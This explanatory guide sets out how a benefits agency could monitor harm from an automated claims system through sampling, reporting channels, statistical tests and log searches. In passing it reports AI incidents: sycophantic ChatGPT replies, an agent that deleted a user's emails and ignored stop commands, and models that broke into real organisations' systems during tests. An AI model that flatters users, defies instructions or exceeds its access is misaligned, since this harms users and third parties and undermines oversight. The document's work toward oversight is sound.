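Mengesha and colleagues suggest a fixed form for the question: how many people in a given group, exposed to the system in a given way, suffer a given event in a given period? The agency might ask, "Among people whose claim the system assessed, how many each quarter lost at least a week's benefit they were entitled to?"

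The wording makes clear in advance that the question counts people, not decisions, and includes anyone who later received the money as a back payment. A question about evictions would be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a search finds few cases that fully match the question but many that partly match it, such as claimants who fell behind with the rent or borrowed money to pay it.

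The agency needs a second question about relatives and friends who lent money or gave up paid work. The list should also include people who abandoned an application, even though the system never made a decision about them.

A policy specialist, an analyst and a clerk who answers claimants' calls can do this in a week. The clerk is there because she probably knows which mistakes staff already correct by hand. The analyst should record the share of claimants in each group that might fare worse, such as people with irregular pay or people who need an interpreter. Step 4 depends on these shares.

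### Step 2: Follow a random sample of people to their outcome

Each month the agency draws 100 adverse decisions at random. Eight weeks later, a reviewer who took no part in the decision reads the file and contacts the person affected. The reviewer asks whether the money ever came, who helped in the meantime, and how much money and time the help took.

At 90 minutes a case, this takes 150 hours a month. Some people won't answer calls, texts or letters, so the agency also needs time for about 25 home visits of two hours each. HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends a payment, which leaves time for follow-up calls.

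The visits matter because people who don't answer the phone may differ from those who do. Suppose that 225 of a quarter's 300 people answer, and the reviewers find that 18 of them, or 8 per cent, lost money they were entitled to. Depending on what happened to the other 75, the rate for all 300 could be from 6 to 31 per cent. The reviewers then visit and reach 45 of the 75, and find that 9 of them lost money they were entitled to. That is 20 per cent, well above the rate among those who answered. Before allowing for sampling error, the overall rate now lies between 9 and 19 per cent, or roughly 1,100 to 2,400 people a quarter.

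People will be reluctant to talk if they think an answer could start a fraud investigation. The review team should promise that their answers won't, and the agency can make the promise credible by keeping the team's notes from its enforcement staff. Reviewers also need the claimant's permission before they ring a sister or a neighbour, since the call reveals that the person claims benefits. When reviewers find a wrong decision, they should have it corrected at once.

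### Step 3: Agree a cause code with food banks, advice centres and helplines

The sample is reliable but slow. Food banks and advisers may see the effects of a new fault within days, but their records seldom separate an agency's mistakes from other causes of hardship. The agency could ask them to add a code for clients who believe their benefit was wrongly refused, cut or stopped. Each partner would then send the agency its weekly count of all clients and of those with the code.

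Suppose 12 partners together see 400 clients a week and normally record the code for 20. If the count varied only by chance, it would reach 34 about once in seven years, so a week with 34 or more deserves a quick check. Holidays and cold weather make real counts vary more than that, so the agency should adjust the limit after a few months of data. It should also track the share of all clients who are coded, because if a large food bank closes, the number of coded cases can fall even if the system is getting worse.

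The count doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong, because some clients will be mistaken about their entitlement and many people never go to a partner. A rise is a reason to read some files, but a flat count is weak evidence that the system is working well.

Asking one more question takes perhaps a minute per client, or nearly seven hours a week across the 12 partners. The agency should pay for those hours, because these organisations are already dealing with the results of its mistakes. It should also agree in writing that they may publish their own figures, because a charity that depends on the agency's money may otherwise hesitate to report a bad month. Charities needn't share clients' names. If a client wants the case corrected quickly, the adviser can pass on a reference number with the client's consent.

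### Step 4: Open a reporting channel for affected people

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it now flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later the company withdrew the change. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complaints worked partly because the problem suited social media. It seemed to affect everyone, and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A wrongly refused benefit claim affects only one household, and a screenshot of it is unlikely to spread.

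Aggregated individual reporting, a proposed formal version of the same process, has three parts. People who deal with one system report their own bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves. The administrator also says in advance which patterns in the reports will lead to which actions.

The last two parts are often missing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. By contrast, officials who run the American database of vaccine side effects look for reactions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. According to Dai and colleagues, no public mechanism of this kind is in mainstream use for AI systems.

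An agency that administers its own reporting system has the most information and can correct the AI system directly, but it can also define the scope too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. The charity Mozilla collected reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's own recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. For a benefits system, a reasonable compromise is to have an ombudsman hold the reports and to require the agency to answer the findings by a fixed date.

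The agency should print the channel's telephone number on every adverse decision letter and accept reports on paper, online, and from relatives and staff. Five or six questions are enough: what happened and when, what the person lost, who helped, and which of the groups from step 1 the person belongs to. A caseworker should also try to put each case right, since few people will report a lost payment just to improve the statistics. The report must stay in the count after the case is settled.

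### Testing whether one group reports more than its share

A list of reports doesn't show whether the system treats some people worse than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability:

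share of reports / share of people exposed = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the same figure for the whole population. Suppose claimants with irregular pay are 10 per cent of those the system assesses but submit 25 per cent of the reports. Their share of reports is then 2.5 times their share of claimants. If they also submit 1.25 times as many reports per harmed person as claimants overall, their risk of harm is 2.5 divided by 1.25, or twice the average.

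Nobody knows the relative reporting exactly, so the administrator chooses a factor, β, by which a group must be over-represented before the test flags it. If β is 1.5 and a flagged group's relative reporting is at most 1.25, the group's true risk is at least 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the average.

The administrator will want to check the figures after every report, but an ordinary significance test repeated that often would eventually raise a false alarm. One version of the new test avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from the group. The odds give her no expected gain unless the group's true share of reports exceeds β times its share of the population. If her money grows enormously, the group is probably over-represented.

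In the example, the limit is 1.5 × 10 per cent, or 15 per cent. With a full stake, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. The test flags the group when her money reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 10 per cent risk of wrongly flagging any of them, the threshold is $200. If a quarter of the reports come from the group, she passes $200 after about 168 reports, 42 of them from the group. An agency that receives 500 reports a year would flag the group in about four months. The published version adjusts the stake after each report, and the administrator may rerun the data with a higher β to see how severe the problem is.

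Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The trial was retrospective, so the team already knew which side effect to examine. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

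The second trial used real American mortgage applications from 2019, with simulated reports. The team looked for groups whose members had healthy finances but were unusually often refused a loan. The results depended on who reported:

| Who was most likely to report | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
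| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

These are averages for the betting version over 100 random orderings of the reports. A modest increase in β can greatly delay the alarm, so Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β. A faster version of the test was less dependable. In one setting, where the applicants with the weakest finances reported most, the first group it flagged had an average true risk only 1.05 times the norm.

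People report less when relatives quickly make up for their losses, so the test may miss a group that gets this informal help, however often the system fails its members. A fault that affects every group equally won't trigger the test at all. The agency still needs the random sample to learn how many people the system has harmed.

### What a search of public posts can add

Some people will complain in public without using the channel. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report the largest search for such posts about AI agents. They looked for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its user or developer didn't intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

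One team collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X that included an image or a link to a conversation, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model discarded about 95 per cent of them. A stronger model scored the rest from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. After the team removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop.

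The search showed that behaviour known mainly from experiments also happens in ordinary use, and it found many cases missing from the news-based AI Incident Database. Monthly incidents rose about fivefold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't easily explain the rise.

But the search can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversations went without trouble. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, or a change in what people post, could explain the growth. Screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood. About three-quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score. X also has many software developers among its users, and people who work under confidentiality rules can't post what they see.

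Benefit claimants are even less likely to publish their letters. The agency may still find a lead to check against its files by spending an hour a week reading local forums and claimants' groups, but it shouldn't treat the number of posts as a measure of anything.

### Step 5: Search the system's own logs

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that their old logs could contain incidents they had missed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began to re-examine its past cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The search took about a day to find them, and the earliest dated from April. Neither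 of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search missed some test runs. It came across them in August, while preparing records for an outside investigator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which an AI model then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

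Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) in August that one of its models had behaved similarly in a test. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test run in May, as Willison (2026) noted. It isn't clear from these two accounts whether a log review found the incidents, so the Anthropic case is the best evidence for searching old logs. The evidence had been in the logs for about three months in one case and seven in another, and nobody had looked for it until a competitor's disclosure.

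A wrong benefit decision is harder to find in records than a connection to the internet, but the same two-stage search can work. Each quarter, software could pick out decisions that staff reversed within 60 days, claims with a large back payment, and files in which someone changed a date of birth after several calls. A reviewer would then read 200 of these. The engineer can check the search against the sample from step 2. If the software picked out only 9 of the 27 wrong decisions found there, it is missing about two-thirds. The engineer should also list every place where records are kept, including the supplier's servers, because the search covers only the logs that someone has included.

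Finding the cause takes more detail, especially if the system is an agent that uses other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends collecting three kinds of information. For example, the system might look up a claimant's earnings in a tax database, which rejects the request because it has received too many. The system then uses last year's earnings instead and refuses the claim.

- Activity logs record the agent's inputs, outputs, stated reasoning and actions, with the time of each. They would show that it had substituted last year's figure.
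- System documentation includes the exact version in use and a log of changes. It would show whether a recent update had introduced the substitution.
- Tool information covers the databases and programs the agent could use, its permissions and any errors. It would show the rejected request.

The claimant's file might contain only the wrong income. Even with full logs, investigators should treat an agent's stated reasoning with caution, because it doesn't always match how the agent reached its decision.

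These logs contain sensitive personal data, so the paper recommends that incident reports include only a redacted version and that investigators can ask for the rest. It suggests keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an investigation begins. The paper gives Anthropic's default at the time as 30 days, which would be too short for the benefits agency, since it doesn't contact its sample for eight weeks and may receive appeals months later. Thirteen months would cover most of these cases and let the agency compare one year with the next.

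An operator that searches its logs may find something it has to report, pay for or explain in court. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to submit and extending them to every company that helps build or deploy a system. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve, require reports of near misses and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Both papers focus on AI developers, but a benefits regulator could adopt the same measures. The regulator could also draw the sample in step 2 itself, so that the agency can't choose which cases to examine.

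### Step 6: Decide in advance what triggers a pause or correction

If managers wait for a bad result before deciding what counts as bad, they will be tempted to explain it away. The agency should publish its triggers before monitoring begins:

| Result | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| At least 45 of the quarter's 300 sampled decisions were wrong | Staff take over all adverse decisions, and existing payments continue until they decide | Same day |
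| Partners record 34 or more coded cases in a week | Reviewers read 50 recent adverse decisions | Two working days |
| The test flags a group | Reviewers compare 200 of the group's decisions with 200 others | Four weeks |
| The logs show the same fault in 20 cases | The agency finds and repays everyone affected, including people who never complained | Four weeks |
| Someone loses a home or goes to hospital after a wrong decision | Investigators examine the case with full logs | Begin the same day |

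The first trigger is set for an agency that tolerates an error rate of 10 per cent among adverse decisions, which is generous. At that rate, chance would produce 45 wrong decisions in fewer than 1 in 100 quarters. If the true rate rose to 20 per cent, the trigger would almost certainly fire.

During a pause, staff would have to take over the roughly 960 adverse decisions the system makes each week. At 20 minutes each, that is 320 hours a week, or about nine full-time people. Some people who aren't entitled to money would also keep receiving it for a while. The threshold for a pause should therefore be higher than the threshold for reading 50 files.

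No trigger depends on the total number of reports, because that number should rise when monitoring improves. Suppose that in the second year, reports increase from 300 to 500 and adverse decisions from 50,000 to 55,000, while the error rate in the random sample falls from 10 to 7 per cent. Wrong decisions have fallen from about 5,000 to 3,850, although someone who saw only the reports would think they had risen by two-thirds. If each report concerns a different wrong decision, the share reported to the agency has risen from 6 to 13 per cent.

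Mengesha and colleagues compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure, and class a system as "escalating" if both are rising. Here exposure has grown and harm per decision has fallen, which they call "mitigating". A mitigating system still needs monitoring because the improvement could reverse. If the trends are too uncertain to tell apart, they leave the system unclassified.

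The comparison works only if the agency draws and reviews its sample the same way each year. It should start sampling at least one quarter before it opens the reporting channel, to establish a baseline. It should always publish the sampled error rate alongside the number of reports. Otherwise, managers will soon learn that the easiest way to improve the figures is to make the channel harder to find.

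The panel that applies the triggers should include someone from outside the agency, and no member should have a savings target. The panel also needs the nine replacement staff to be trained and available. Without them, a pause would leave thousands of claims undecided, and the panel would have a strong reason to let the system keep running.
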